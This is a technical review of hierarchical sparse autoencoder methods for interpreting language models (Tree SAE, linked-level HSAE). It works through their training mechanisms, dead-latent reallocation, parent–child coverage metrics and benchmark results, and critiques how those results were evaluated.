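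Here $\hat{e}_l$ is the reconstruction, from layer $l$'s dead latents, of the error that remains after layers 1 to $l$. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, makes nearly the same change to nested-prefix SAEs, which originally used a single auxiliary loss for the whole dictionary. The paper argues that a short prefix leaves a much larger error than the full dictionary does, so a dead latent in the first block learns little from the full dictionary's error. With separate losses, the nested-prefix SAEs had fewer dead latents and scored better, especially when few latents could be active.

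A separate loss for each layer still doesn't guarantee that a revived child can fire. Cao and colleagues select dead latents by their pre-gating scores, and their formula leaves out the gate. If the code does the same, a child may learn to match an error that occurs mostly when its parent is silent.

### Giving dead children a new parent

Cao and colleagues' other remedy is to move the child. For each layer, an algorithm first works out how many children every possible parent ought to have. Each parent $p$ has a capacity $C_p$, and if it has $k_p$ children, each of them gets a payoff of $C_p/k_p$, which stands for the child's chance to fire and learn. The algorithm looks for the numbers that make the worst payoff as large as possible:

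$$k^* = \arg\max_{k}\; \min_{p\,:\,k_p > 0} \frac{C_p}{k_p} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_p k_p = s_l$$

A greedy rule solves this exactly by assigning the children one at a time, each to the parent whose payoff would be highest after receiving it. Suppose three parents have capacities of 12, 6 and 3, and the layer has four children.

| Child | Payoff offered by each parent (12, 6, 3) | Goes to |
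|---|---|---|
| First | 12, 6, 3 | The parent with 12 |
| Second | 6, 6, 3 | The parent with 12 (a tie) |
| Third | 4, 6, 3 | The parent with 6 |
| Fourth | 4, 3, 3 | The parent with 12 |

The parents end up with 3, 1 and 0 children. The payoffs are $12/3 = 4$ and $6/1 = 6$, so the minimum is 4. A split of 2, 1 and 1 would divide the children more evenly among the parents, but would leave one child with a payoff of only 3.

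Cao and colleagues prove that a minimum payoff of $\tau$ is possible exactly when

$$\sum_p \Big\lfloor \frac{C_p}{\tau} \Big\rfloor \ge s_l$$

where the brackets round down. A parent can take at most $C_p/\tau$ children before their payoff drops below $\tau$, and these maximum numbers have to add up to enough places. In the example, $\tau = 4$ allows $3 + 1 + 0 = 4$ places, which is just enough, while anything higher allows at most 3. Some parliaments share out seats by the same arithmetic, dividing each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that method is known to favour large parties somewhat.

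Each time a parent fires on an input, the algorithm adds the training loss to that parent's capacity. This is meant to give more children to parents that fire often, because those children will have more chances to learn, and to parents that fire when the reconstruction is poor, because there is more left to explain. However, Cao and colleagues describe the added amount as the "batch loss". If this is an average over the 5,120 inputs of a batch, it will hardly differ from one parent to another, and capacity will be little more than a count of firings.

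Allocating children by a count of firings would noticeably affect the shape of the tree. In the four-layer version with an L0 of 32, the 10,752 children in layer 4 have to share parents that fire about 30 times per token in total, 21 of them in layer 1. A parent would have to fire on roughly one token in 400 to get its first layer-4 child. An average layer-1 latent fires on one token in 73 and would get several. An average latent in layer 2 (one token in 600) or layer 3 (one in 2,300) would get none. Most layer-4 latents would then have parents in layer 1, and few chains would pass through all four layers. The explicit rule for which latents may be parents is much looser, requiring only one firing in every 50,000 tokens.

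### Which children move, and when

The algorithm computes an ideal number of living children for each parent in the layer, but it moves only dead children. It assigns them to parents that have fewer living children than the ideal. Living children stay with their parent even if it has too many, so the tree approaches the ideal numbers only gradually.

The procedure picks a new parent that has room, without comparing the child's direction with the parent's. Any relation in meaning has to develop afterwards, as the child learns from the inputs on which that parent is active. Linked-level HSAE instead links latents because they are already similar.

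Cao and colleagues trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small with a learning rate of 0.0001. They used 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, which is about 98,000 steps at 5,120 tokens per step. The first reallocation happens after 3,000 steps, and the interval then increases "by two" each time up to a maximum of 10,000. The interval presumably doubles, since adding two steps each time would never bring it near the maximum. Reallocations in the first half of training would then happen at steps 3,000, 9,000, 19,000, 29,000, 39,000 and 49,000.

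At about step 50,000, all the latents that are still dead move to the root, where no parent gates them. Cao and colleagues found that this improved reconstruction and left fewer latents dead, but part of the improvement comes from giving up the hierarchy for latents that didn't fit into it. On Gemma-2-2B, Cao and colleagues also found it helpful to reserve a minimum number of places under the root from the start.

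### Almost no dead latents, or many?

Cao and colleagues tested reallocation by training a four-layer Tree SAE with an L0 of 32, with and without it. They describe this as the hardest setting for avoiding dead latents. Without reallocation, 8% of layer 3's latents were dead (about 740, or 3% of the dictionary), while layer 2 had recovered fully by the end of training. With reallocation, almost no latents were dead in any layer from step 40,000 on. The later move to the root can't explain this, because it had not happened yet. The share of dead latents also dropped steeply when latents moved, which is good evidence that reallocation reduces dead latents.

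Tree SAE's developers list "a high number of dead features compared to other SAEs" as a limitation. They blame its rigid structure and doubt that a better allocation algorithm would solve the problem.

The auxiliary loss may account for the difference. Both ablation runs used it in all four layers. In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues used it only in layer 1, with Gao and colleagues' usual weight of 1/32, and set it to zero in layers 2 to 4. They accepted more dead latents in exchange for better reconstruction. The near-zero rate therefore comes from a different configuration than the benchmark scores. For other language models, they suggest a smaller weight of 1/128, which they found could help on Gemma-2-2B.

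In the ablation, even a fixed tree kept 92% of layer 3 alive when every layer had an auxiliary loss. No run used reallocation alone, the setup closest to that of layers 2 to 4 in the main models, so it is hard to say how well moving children works when nothing else helps revive them.

The gates may not be responsible for all the dead latents. In the *SynthSAEBench* experiments, ungated nested-prefix SAEs had clearly more dead latents than flat SAEs at an L0 of 15, though many of those latents still fired occasionally. Tree SAE uses the same nested-prefix loss and gives its deepest layers very few slots, so some of its latents might have died even without gates.

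Cao and colleagues suggest soft gating. To help dead children, a soft gate would have to let part of their signal through while the parent is off. Scaling the child by the strength of its parent wouldn't do this, because an inactive parent would still multiply the child by zero. But a gate that let the signal through would lose the hard gate's main benefit, the guarantee that a child never fires without its parent.

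### What the learned trees contain

One published tree, from a four-layer Tree SAE with an L0 of 80, starts from a layer-1 latent that fires on the names of entities and corporations and on the text around them. Its descendants separate company names from the rest and then divide the related concepts more finely. Another tree, from a two-layer version, starts from a latent for adjectives followed by a noun, and its children respond to particular cases such as "subsequent", "various" and "wanted". This second hierarchy is real but shallow, because it only breaks a part of speech into individual words, which a person could have done with a dictionary.

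In Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues found that the average co-activation rate among children of the same parent stayed below 3% at every sparsity level. It rose from 1.3% at an L0 of 32 to 2.7% at an L0 of 80 in the two-layer version, and from 1.0% to 2.8% in the four-layer version. They take this as a sign that the children represent different aspects of the parent. Tree SAE has no rule to prevent siblings from firing together, whereas H-SAE keeps only one child per parent.

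The low rate rules out a tree full of duplicates, because two copies of the same latent under one parent would fire on the same inputs. It is weaker evidence that siblings differ in meaning, because two latents could divide the same company names between them at random and never fire together. Siblings also have few chances to fire together. In the two-layer version with an L0 of 32, about 26 parents but only six children are active on each token, so most active parents have no active child. Comparing siblings with random pairs from the same layer would show how much of the separation is due to the tree.

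Cao and colleagues also studied the geometry of siblings for three parents. They collected activation vectors on which the children fired and projected them onto a plane with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. In two of the three cases, the children's encoder vectors pointed towards the matching clusters of activations. In the third, one encoder vector pointed the opposite way, which they attributed to overlapping children or to a projection that failed to separate them. The two matches are less surprising than they look, because a latent fires when the input has a large dot product with its encoder row. The inputs that activate it therefore tend to lie in that direction whether or not the latent corresponds to a real concept.

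### More than one parent

The allocation vector gives each latent only one parent, but many concepts seem to need more. A latent for guide dogs belongs under both dogs and disability. In a Tree SAE, it has to be placed under one of them, and it is inactive whenever that parent is. Bussmann and colleagues had the same problem when they drew trees of latents from trained SAEs of different sizes. Some latents matched several parents, and the researchers kept only the strongest match to keep the diagram a tree.

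*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) drops the one-parent restriction with an adaptive graph SAE, in which a latent can have several parents. In one example from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent has three parents, one of which responds to "appeal" and "appellant". A Tree SAE could have kept only one of the three. Each parent is active on most of the inputs that activate the child, but also on many others. All three are active together on more than nine tenths of the child's inputs, and their joint activity identifies those inputs much more specifically than any single parent's does. The researchers also tried to predict the child's contribution to the reconstruction from its parents, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best single parent scored 0.25, while a set of three scored 0.46 even with one of the true parents replaced by another latent. A single example can't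 show how common such latents are.

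## Can a feature tree be learned without gates?

Because linked-level HSAE has no gates, a badly placed child can keep firing and learning until the algorithm finds it a better parent. The lack of gates also means that the tree describes the network only approximately. In the main experiment, nearly a quarter of child firings occurred without the parent firing.

### Four complete reconstructions

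In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues train four SAEs together on 100 million activation vectors from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs have 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. They use the JumpReLU activation rule, under which a latent outputs its score if the score exceeds a learned threshold and zero otherwise. This rule doesn't fix the number of active latents, so each level also has a sparsity penalty. The training procedure tracks a running average of each level's L0 and adjusts the penalty's weight to bring L0 gradually to a target of 50 in the main runs.

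Each level reconstructs the whole activation, so the coarsest level represents the input with about 50 broad latents, and the finest represents the same input again with about 50 narrower ones. Removing the dog latent changes only the coarse reconstruction.

Outside the coarsest level, 80% of the latents are linked to a parent. That makes about 22,900 links for 14,336 possible parents, an average of 1.6 children each, so many possible parents must have only one child or none.

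### How training ties parents to children

The constraint loss asks each parent to output what its children output together. If $z$ is a latent's value, $d$ its decoder vector and $C(p)$ the set of parent $p$'s children, the loss penalises the difference

$$\rho \sum_p \Big\| z_p d_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} z_c d_c \Big\|^2, \qquad \rho = 0.01$$

Suppose the fine level has a corgi latent with decoder $d + c$ and a greyhound latent with decoder $d + g$, where $d$, $c$ and $g$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If the two breeds are equally common, the parent vector closest to both is their average, $d + (c + g)/2$, which still contains part of each breed's direction. This breed-specific part has a length of 0.71, whereas with sixteen equally common breeds it would have a length of only 0.25. Parents with as few as two children are therefore probably rather impure versions of the broad concept.

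The penalty applies in both directions, which makes it quite different from a gate.

| Which latents have high scores | With a hard gate | With a link |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | Both fire, and their vectors add up | Both fire, and the loss rises with the difference between their outputs |
| Child only | The child stays off | The child fires, and the loss rises |
| Parent only | The parent fires without a penalty | The parent fires, and the loss rises |

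If the dog parent has no poodle child, firing on a poodle adds to the constraint loss. Not firing would usually add more to the total loss, because the coarse level would then fail to reconstruct the dog direction, and reconstruction error is weighted a hundred times as heavily as disagreement. The constraint matters more when the reconstruction loss is the same whichever latent fires. If a "dog" latent and a "pet" latent could both supply the same direction, even a small penalty can determine which of them fires along with the corgi latent.

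The second mechanism randomly replaces a parent's contribution to the coarse reconstruction with its children's contributions, at a rate of 5% during training. The paper's formula keeps the parent with probability $r$, which would reverse the procedure. This must be a slip, because Luo and colleagues also write that setting $\rho$ and $r$ to zero gives independent SAEs.

The swap turns out to contain the constraint loss. Write $P_p$ for a parent's output and $Q_p$ for the sum of its children's outputs. If each parent is swapped independently, the expected reconstruction error is

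$$\Big\| x - \sum_p \big((1-r)P_p + r\,Q_p\big) \Big\|^2 + r(1-r) \sum_p \| P_p - Q_p \|^2$$

The last sum is the same disagreement between parent and children, now weighted by $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. The first term also requires the children to fit in with the other active latents of the coarse level.

### Choosing the links

Every 5,000 training steps, the algorithm compares each latent's encoder row with those of the next coarser level and picks the most similar latent as its parent. It then leaves the weakest 20% of matches unlinked. One pass over the data at 1,024 vectors per step takes about 98,000 steps, enough for 19 rounds of linking. Unlike Tree SAE's reallocation, this procedure can also move latents that are not dead. Luo and colleagues also tried linking by decoder similarity and by how often latents fire together. The results were almost the same, so they kept encoder similarity,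 which takes little compute.

This rule depends on children repeating their parent's direction. A merged corgi latent with decoder $d + c$ has a cosine of 0.71 with a dog latent at $d$. If the fine level instead learned the ideal dictionary, with $d$ and $c$ in separate latents, the corgi latent would have a cosine of zero with the dog parent. The parent's only good match would be its copy, the fine level's own dog latent. Linked-level HSAE therefore finds trees mainly where the fine levels have split or merged concepts.

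A toy experiment in *When Trees Are Not Enough* fits this argument. The data mixed 24 known features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. Linked-level HSAE recovered 23 of the features but only two of the eight single-parent links. It recovered none of the two-parent sets, because its design rules them out.

### How often parents and children agree

In their main comparison, Luo and colleagues use a tree built after training as the baseline. They train four SAEs of the same sizes separately, then link the latents by the same similarity rule. Any advantage over this baseline must come from training the latents and links together.

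They report activation coverage, which is the probability that a parent is active when its child is, and the probability that a child is active when its parent is. Both are averaged over all links. They also predict that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. The Hamming distance is the number of parents for which this prediction is wrong, so lower is better. In each pair of figures below, linked-level HSAE comes first and the baseline second.

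| Model and layer | L0 | Parent active, given child | Child active, given parent | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 50 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 50 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 80 | 0.749 / 0.634 | 0.421 / 0.326 | 36.2 / 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 100 | 0.747 / 0.619 | 0.415 / 0.317 | 46.3 / 78.9 |
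| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 50 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 50 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

Joint training improves every figure. At layer 13 with an L0 of 50, it cuts the share of child firings that occur without the parent by about a third, from 34% to 23%. The Hamming distance grows with L0 mainly because more latents are active. The distance divided by L0 stays between 0.43 and 0.46 for linked-level HSAE at this layer, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the baseline.

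The result for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, is much weaker. On average, a child fires without its parent about two thirds of the time, and joint training barely changes this. Yet the Hamming distance falls by 38%, nearly as much as on Gemma. The measures may differ because the probabilities count every link equally, while the distance depends mostly on latents that fire often. Joint training could have aligned the common latents and left many rare ones unaligned. Luo and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a specific architecture. Their conclusion is fair for the direction of the effect, but most children in the Qwen tree usually fire without their parents, so the hierarchy is weak.

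Luo and colleagues' baseline could also have been stronger. It discards only the weakest fifth of links, judged by similarity. Grandien and colleagues, who build graphs from trained image SAEs, instead keep a link only if the parent is active for at least 90% of the child's total activation. About a third of a flat TopK dictionary's latents remained in the graph. Because this kind of filter guarantees high coverage for the links it keeps, a fuller comparison would show how coverage changes with the number of latents in the tree.

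A parent whose only child is an exact copy of it would also score perfectly on all three measures. Such copies are a real possibility because every level has to reconstruct the whole input, so a concept that doesn't divide further still needs a latent at each level. Top-level latents with several children had automated interpretability scores 2.49% higher on average than those with one child, so single-child families look somewhat less useful.

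### Do the links make sense?

The published trees are easy to follow. In one, a general latent for time divides into daily and longer timescales. The daily branch has separate latents for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day such as morning and afternoon. The longer branch divides into adverbs and weeks, so it mixes a grammatical category with a semantic one. Another tree divides writing and language into writing, reading, text content and written material, and divides written material further into documents and paper. Luo and colleagues warn that such labels oversimplify what the latents respond to.

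In a broader test, a language model, Qwen3-Max, judged 5,000 sampled linked pairs. For each latent, it saw the ten texts that activated the latent most and five more sampled in proportion to activation. It decided whether one latent's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other's. It accepted more pairs from linked-level HSAE than from the baseline, though the paper gives the rates only in a chart. The prompt did not identify the supposed parent, so a pair linked the wrong way round could also pass.

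They also plotted the activations that trigger sibling latents and found them closer together than those that trigger unrelated latents. This is weak evidence, because siblings share a parent only if their encoder rows resemble that parent's. A more informative result is that siblings fired together no more often than in the baseline, which suggests that the constraint doesn't fill families with duplicates.

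*When Trees Are Not Enough* independently tests linked-level HSAE on the same layer, with a different activation rule. It compares the method with searching a trained flat SAE for the parents that best explain each latent.

| Share of single-parent links that pass | Linked-level HSAE | Links found in a flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The link predicts activations reliably on new data | 92.9% | 71.5% |
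| The child improves reconstruction beyond its parent | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| A language model accepts the relation from the latents' labels | 56.9% | 69.1% |

The second row largely resolves the concern about copies, because an exact copy would add nothing to its parent. The third row contradicts the judge's preference in Luo and colleagues' experiment. This is most likely because the baseline was stronger, since the search could leave any latent without a parent and was therefore freer to skip doubtful links. Training parents and children together evidently makes them behave more consistently, but it doesn't guarantee that a reader would recognise a relation between them.

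About 51% of linked-level HSAE's links passed all three tests, compared with 41% for the flat SAE. The flat SAE's figure includes links to several parents, which passed much less often. If half of the sample was links to several parents, as seems likely from the percentages, at least 49% of the flat SAE's single-parent links passed. Joint training may therefore have no advantage when only single-parent links are counted.

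### Effects on the individual levels

To check whether the tree made the latents worse, Luo and colleagues ran each level through SAEBench as a separate SAE. Variance explained was within 0.002 of the baseline at every size. The table gives the other scores for the largest level, and higher is better in every row. The last column shows the smallest difference that exceeds the tests' own noise, which Chanin (2026) measured in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by rerunning the tests on one fixed SAE.

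| Test | What it measures | Linked-level HSAE | Baseline | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | How fully the main latent for a first letter does its own job | 0.922 | 0.844 | Not tested |
| AutoInterp | How well a written description predicts a latent's firing | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether latents can change one attribute of an entity in isolation | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.004 |
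| SCR | How much bias in a classifier disappears when the responsible latents are removed | 0.324 | 0.338 | About 0.03 |
| Sparse probing | How well five latents identify an attribute such as profession | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.012 |

The absorption score is one minus SAEBench's "absorption fraction". *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that this fraction also counts partial absorption. Linked-level HSAE therefore halves the absorbed fraction, from 0.156 to 0.078. Its advantage appears mainly at larger sizes, with a score of 0.951 against 0.901 at 8,192 latents and almost no difference at the two smaller sizes. The independent test also showed much less absorption than in a flat SAE, 10% compared with 51%.

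The design wasn't intended to reduce absorption, and it isn't obvious why it does so at the finest level, where latents have no children. The constraint could work through the level above. Suppose a coarse latent for words starting with S fires on "short" and has the finest level's S latent as a child. If the "short" latent has a different parent, the constraint adds a penalty when the S latent doesn't fire. If both are children of the coarse latent, either can satisfy the constraint by firing, so absorption can continue.

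The SCR gap at the largest size is within the noise, and Chanin advises against using SCR, partly because it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones on synthetic data. The RAVEL gap of 0.007 exceeds the test's noise, but that noise estimate doesn't include variation between training runs. The RAVEL gap is larger at the coarser levels, with scores of 0.582 against 0.609 at 4,096 latents and 0.521 against 0.539 at 2,048. Parents that average over their children could well be harder to use for changing one attribute at a time.

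### What happens when the tree is more rigid

The ablations measure Hamming distance on Gemma-2-2B, with one part of the method changed at a time.

| Version | Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.3 |
| No random swap | 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| Every latent linked to a parent | 24.0 |
| Tree fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| No constraint loss | 29.7 |
| Tree built after separate training | 36.1 |

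The constraint loss accounts for most of the improvement in agreement. Adding the swap raises agreement by only another 0.9, which makes sense if the two losses affect training in similar ways. The swap alone is much less effective than the constraint loss alone, although its implied weight looks larger. The two losses may be scaled differently, so their weights may not be comparable. Stronger settings for either loss improved agreement further but eventually made the reconstructions worse.

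Luo and colleagues take the fixed tree's worse score as evidence that latents and links need to develop together. A tree chosen early, while the latents were still forming, retains 80% of the improvement over the baseline. This suggests that training can also adapt latents to links that it would later have changed. A low Hamming distance therefore shows that parents and children agree, but it is weak evidence that the language model organises its concepts in that particular tree.

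Linking every latent to a parent raises the distance by 2.7. The researchers conclude that some latents don't belong under any available parent, which is plausible for concepts with no broader relative in the dictionary. However, this version's score includes the weakest fifth of the links, which the full method leaves out. Scoring both versions on the same 80% of latents would show whether forcing the weak links also makes the good ones worse.

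The binary tree, which limits each parent to two children, is only 1.5 worse than the full method. Each level has exactly twice as many latents as the one above, so there is still room for every child, but parents that had more than two lose the extras. Luo and colleagues infer that concepts naturally divide into more than two parts. But the average parent has fewer than two children even without the limit, so a few parents with many children would be enough to produce so small a difference.

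## Are the learned parent–child pairs real?

The co-activation figures for linked-level HSAE were informative because they could have been low. In a gated design they cannot be. Cao and colleagues use activation coverage for the share of a child's firings on which its parent also fires:

$$\mathrm{cov}(p,c) = \Pr\big(f_p(x) > 0 \;\big|\; f_c(x) > 0\big)$$

Here $f_p$ and $f_c$ are the values of the parent and the child. Gating makes coverage 100% for every pair in a Tree SAE or an H-SAE, whatever the two latents mean. If the reallocation algorithm attached the corgi latent to a comma latent, the corgi latent would fire only where the comma latent fired, so coverage would still be 100%.

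Coverage can fall below 100% if it is computed from the child's score before the gate. The link is plausible if the corgi latent scores highly almost only on inputs where "dog" is active, and it looks arbitrary if the gate suppresses most of the corgi latent's high scores. This measure would be somewhat harsh, because the child never trains on inputs where its parent is off, so even a sound pair can be expected to have some stray high scores there.

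### Unrelated pairs with high coverage

Cao and colleagues found such pairs in their own trees. Latent 3098 of a four-layer Tree SAE fires on 20% of all tokens. For all ten of its children that they examined, the parent's decoder vector had little to do with the child's concept. Such pairs are likely among very active latents because reallocation gives these latents the most children. Latent 3098 has perhaps 70 from layer 4 alone.

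The problem also affects less active latents. In a two-layer version, latent 1343 responds to expressions of time. One of its children responds to Monday, which makes sense, but another responds to political parties.

Ungated SAEs have the same problem to a lesser degree. Cao and colleagues looked at two latents in a nested-prefix SAE that a third latent covered on more than 98% of their firings. One was a specialised case of the broader latent. The other represented a different concept and fired on inputs where the supposed parent had weak, spurious activations. Coverage doesn't distinguish weak activations from strong ones. In a TopK SAE, by contrast, five children with equally high coverage were all related to their parent. High coverage is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate pairs in an ungated SAE, but the candidates need a second check.

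### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues' second check, the reconstruction condition, compares the decoder vectors of the parent and child, $u_p$ and $u_c$, with $w$, the true direction of the child's concept in the language model's activations. Both $\cos(u_p, w)$ and $\cos(u_c, w)$ must be high. In the running example, a corgi input is $w = d + c$. The dog latent's vector $d$ and the corgi latent's vector $c$ each have a cosine of 0.71 with $w$, whereas a comma latent's vector would have a cosine near zero.

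Finding $w$ is difficult. The child's decoder vector can't serve as $w$, because in the ideal dictionary it contains only what corgis add to dogs and is perpendicular to the parent's. Cao and colleagues found that the child's encoder row doesn't work either, because its cosine with the parent's decoder vector is low for correct and incorrect pairs alike. They instead train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation vector whether the child fires, and use its weights as $w$.

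The reconstruction condition isn't sufficient by itself either. For the Monday latent's probe, the time latent ranked third among all latents in the dictionary, and a latent that fires on "Mon" and "Poly" ranked second. That latent seems to represent numerical prefixes, and presumably ranked high because of the shared letters. Alignment alone would have made it Monday's parent. Cao and colleagues conclude that coverage ensures that a parent is general enough to include the child's concept, while the reconstruction condition ensures that the parent is specific enough to be related to that concept.

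### Why training should align parent and child

Cao and colleagues argue that the gate and the multi-level loss together push pairs towards the reconstruction condition. Their argument assumes that the input contains a single concept and that the two decoder vectors are nearly perpendicular.

Let the input be $x = 2w$, where $w$, $u_p$ and $u_c$ have length 1. The parent has value $a$ and the child value $b$. The loss has one term for the parent alone and one for both latents:

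$$\|x - a\,u_p\|^2 + \|x - a\,u_p - b\,u_c\|^2$$

The child can contribute only if the gate is open, so $a$ must be above zero whenever $b$ is. The parent's vector then enters both terms. If it points away from $w$, it makes both errors worse. If it has a positive cosine $\rho$ with $w$, the best value for $a$ is $2\rho$, which lowers each error by $4\rho^2$. The child appears only in the second term, and with cosine $\sigma$ it lowers that error by $4\sigma^2$. With both values at their best, the total loss is

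$$8 - 8\rho^2 - 4\sigma^2$$

An unrelated parent with a perfectly aligned child ($\rho = 0$, $\sigma = 1$) gives a loss of 4, because even a vanishingly small $a$ opens the gate. If both latents have a cosine of 0.71 with $w$, the loss is 2. Training can therefore lower the loss by turning the parent towards the child's concept. The gate guarantees that the parent is active on every input where the child fires. In a nested-prefix SAE, the parent could be off, and that input would then not pull on its vector.

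With only one concept in the data, the same formula gives a minimum loss of 0 at $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$, where the parent has fully learned the child's concept and the child has nothing left to reconstruct. In practice, a dog latent doesn't reach this solution because it also has to help reconstruct greyhounds and poodles, which the one-concept assumption leaves out.

That assumption also leaves out the case that seems to cause trouble in real trees, where the parent fires because its own concept is present and the child adds an unrelated one. An example is the input $u_p + 2w$, with $u_p$ perpendicular to $w$. Training still pulls the parent's vector towards $w$ on this input. But a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens is also pulled towards many other concepts, so any one child has very little influence on it. The argument is thus most convincing for narrow parents with few children.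 Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their trees still contain pairs that violate the condition.

### The hierarchy test

To measure how often pairs satisfy the condition, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each SAE's dictionary and took the top five children of each. They trained a probe for every child and ranked the dictionary's decoder vectors by their alignment with that probe. A pair satisfies the condition if parent and child are both in the top five of this ranking. With 24,576 latents, a parent chosen at random would be in the top five about once in 5,000 times.

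For the SAEs without built-in parent–child links, the researchers inferred links using masked cosine similarity, which compares the activations of two latents on the inputs where the child is active. They also applied this search to the Tree SAE, selecting as many children per parent as the tree assigns.

Cao and colleagues show the rates only in charts. Tree SAEs had substantially more qualifying pairs than nested-prefix, Matching Pursuit and TopK SAEs at every sparsity level, whether the links came from the tree or from the search. Links from the tree qualified slightly more often than links from the search. Tree SAEs also had more qualifying pairs than nested-prefix SAEs at dictionary sizes of 6,144 and 49,152 latents.

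The small gap between the tree and the search is less surprising than it looks. Cao and colleagues tried four variants of masked cosine similarity, and the one that reduces activations to on or off without rescaling them worked best. On $n$ inputs where the child fires, with the parent active on $m$ of them, this variant equals

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

which is the square root of coverage. It therefore ranks pairs exactly as coverage does. In a Tree SAE, every child in the tree has the maximum score, so the search probably returns many of the tree's own pairs.

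The Tree SAE's good score is unsurprising, because the same researchers designed the model, the condition and the test, and the training loss encourages the property that the test measures. The comparison with nested-prefix SAEs partly answers this objection. Those SAEs share the Tree SAE's multi-level loss, so the loss alone can't explain the difference in scores. The gate seems to contribute, perhaps with help from reallocation.

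The probe is a more serious concern because it can give a real parent a low score and an unrelated parent a high one. In a perfect, noiseless dog and corgi pair, the probe has to separate corgis ($d + c$) from other dogs ($d$) and from everything else (0). The direction $c$ is enough to do this, so a fully trained probe can ignore $d$, which gives the dog parent a cosine of zero. In an unrelated gated pair, a comma parent with vector $m$ might gate a corgi child with vector $g$, so that the child fires only when both concepts are present. To separate $m + g$ from $m$ alone and $g$ alone by the widest margin, the probe has to weight the two directions equally, which gives the comma parent a cosine of 0.71.

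Real probes are less extreme because they train on noisy data for a limited time. The low alignment of latent 3098 with its ten children also shows that the gate doesn't always produce false matches. But the result depends on which inputs serve as negative examples. Training the probe on the child's ungated scores would remove the gate's influence. Replacing the classifier with the average of the child's activating inputs minus the overall average would properly credit a true parent.

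Ranking also penalises dictionaries with many similar latents. If a flat SAE has six latents that respond to Monday in different contexts, they can fill the top five and exclude a good parent. Some of the TopK SAE's deficit may come from this crowding rather than from a lack of related pairs.

Cao and colleagues also offer evidence for the condition from TopK SAEs. They took 100 parents with their 20 best-covered children and found that pairs with higher coverage generally passed the reconstruction test more often. The two criteria therefore tend to agree, but this is rather circular as support for the reconstruction test, because it assumes that coverage indicates which pairs are hierarchical.

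### An outside test on Gemma

All the hierarchy results above come from one layer of GPT-2 small. *When Trees Are Not Enough* trained its own Tree SAE and nested-prefix SAE on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and applied the same three checks to them as to linked-level HSAE. For the nested-prefix SAE, it inferred links between neighbouring blocks from activations and kept each latent's best parent if the match was strong enough.

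| Share of links that pass | Tree SAE, links from the tree | Nested-prefix SAE, inferred links |
|---|---|---|
| The link predicts activations reliably on new data | 24.6% | 48.3% |
| The child improves reconstruction beyond its parent | 24.1% | 54.5% |
| A language model accepts the relation | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| All three | 18.8% | 22.4% |

All of the Tree SAE's links have perfect coverage, but fewer than one in five passed all three checks, compared with about half for linked-level HSAE. Cao and colleagues found an advantage over nested-prefix training that doesn't appear here.

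In the Tree SAE, the same links tend to fail all three checks. Roughly a quarter of the links pass each check, and most of those pass the other two as well. If the checks were independent, only about 1.4% of links would pass all three. So the tree seems to contain a minority of good links and a large majority that fail nearly every check. Many of the failing children may fire too rarely to contribute much, which would fit the high number of dead latents in this design. Link selection also differs, since the tree's pairs include weak ones that a similarity threshold would have removed.

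The predictive check may be unfair to gated designs. *When Trees Are Not Enough* proposes finding parents by comparing the parent's output vector with the child's. In an ideal gated pair, the two vectors are perpendicular, so one can't be used to predict the other. If the predictive check works the same way, it favours children that repeat their parent's direction, as linked-level HSAE's children do. But this doesn't explain the low scores on the other two checks.

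The replication's Tree SAE also seems to have trained poorly. In toy data with 24 known features, it recovered only 10, compared with 19 for the nested-prefix SAE and all 24 for a flat one. On Gemma, the replication applied the gate after TopK without refilling the emptied slots, leaving about 41 latents active instead of the intended 50. The researchers were also testing a competitor to their own design, which came out best with 70% of links passing. Their result therefore doesn't refute Cao and colleagues, but it is a good reason not to assume that the GPT-2 result carries over to other models.

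### What each kind of evidence can establish

Each of these methods has its own way of accepting a false pair or rejecting a real one.

| Evidence | How an unrelated pair can pass | How a real pair can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | The parent is active on most inputs, or a gate forces the overlap | The child has absorbed the parent's direction, so the parent stays off |
| Language-model judge | The latents have related descriptions but separate roles in the model | One latent has a poor description, or the relation is hard to put into words |
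| Probe | The gate makes the parent's activity part of what the probe has to predict | The child's own direction is enough for the probe |
| Intervention | The effects overlap because the parent promotes nearly everything | Other latents carry the same information and hide the effect |

Some co-activation statistics remain informative under a gate. Grandien and colleagues treat coverage as only one of several requirements for a meaningful hierarchy. They also require a parent's strength to rise and fall with that of its most active child, measured over inputs where at least one child is active. A gate doesn't control how strongly the parent activates, so this correlation can be low even when coverage is perfect, and it probably would be for latent 3098. Siblings must also resemble one another, and a parent with both Monday and political parties among its children would be unlikely to meet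 that requirement. They applied their measures to image SAEs, so the requirements would need testing on text.

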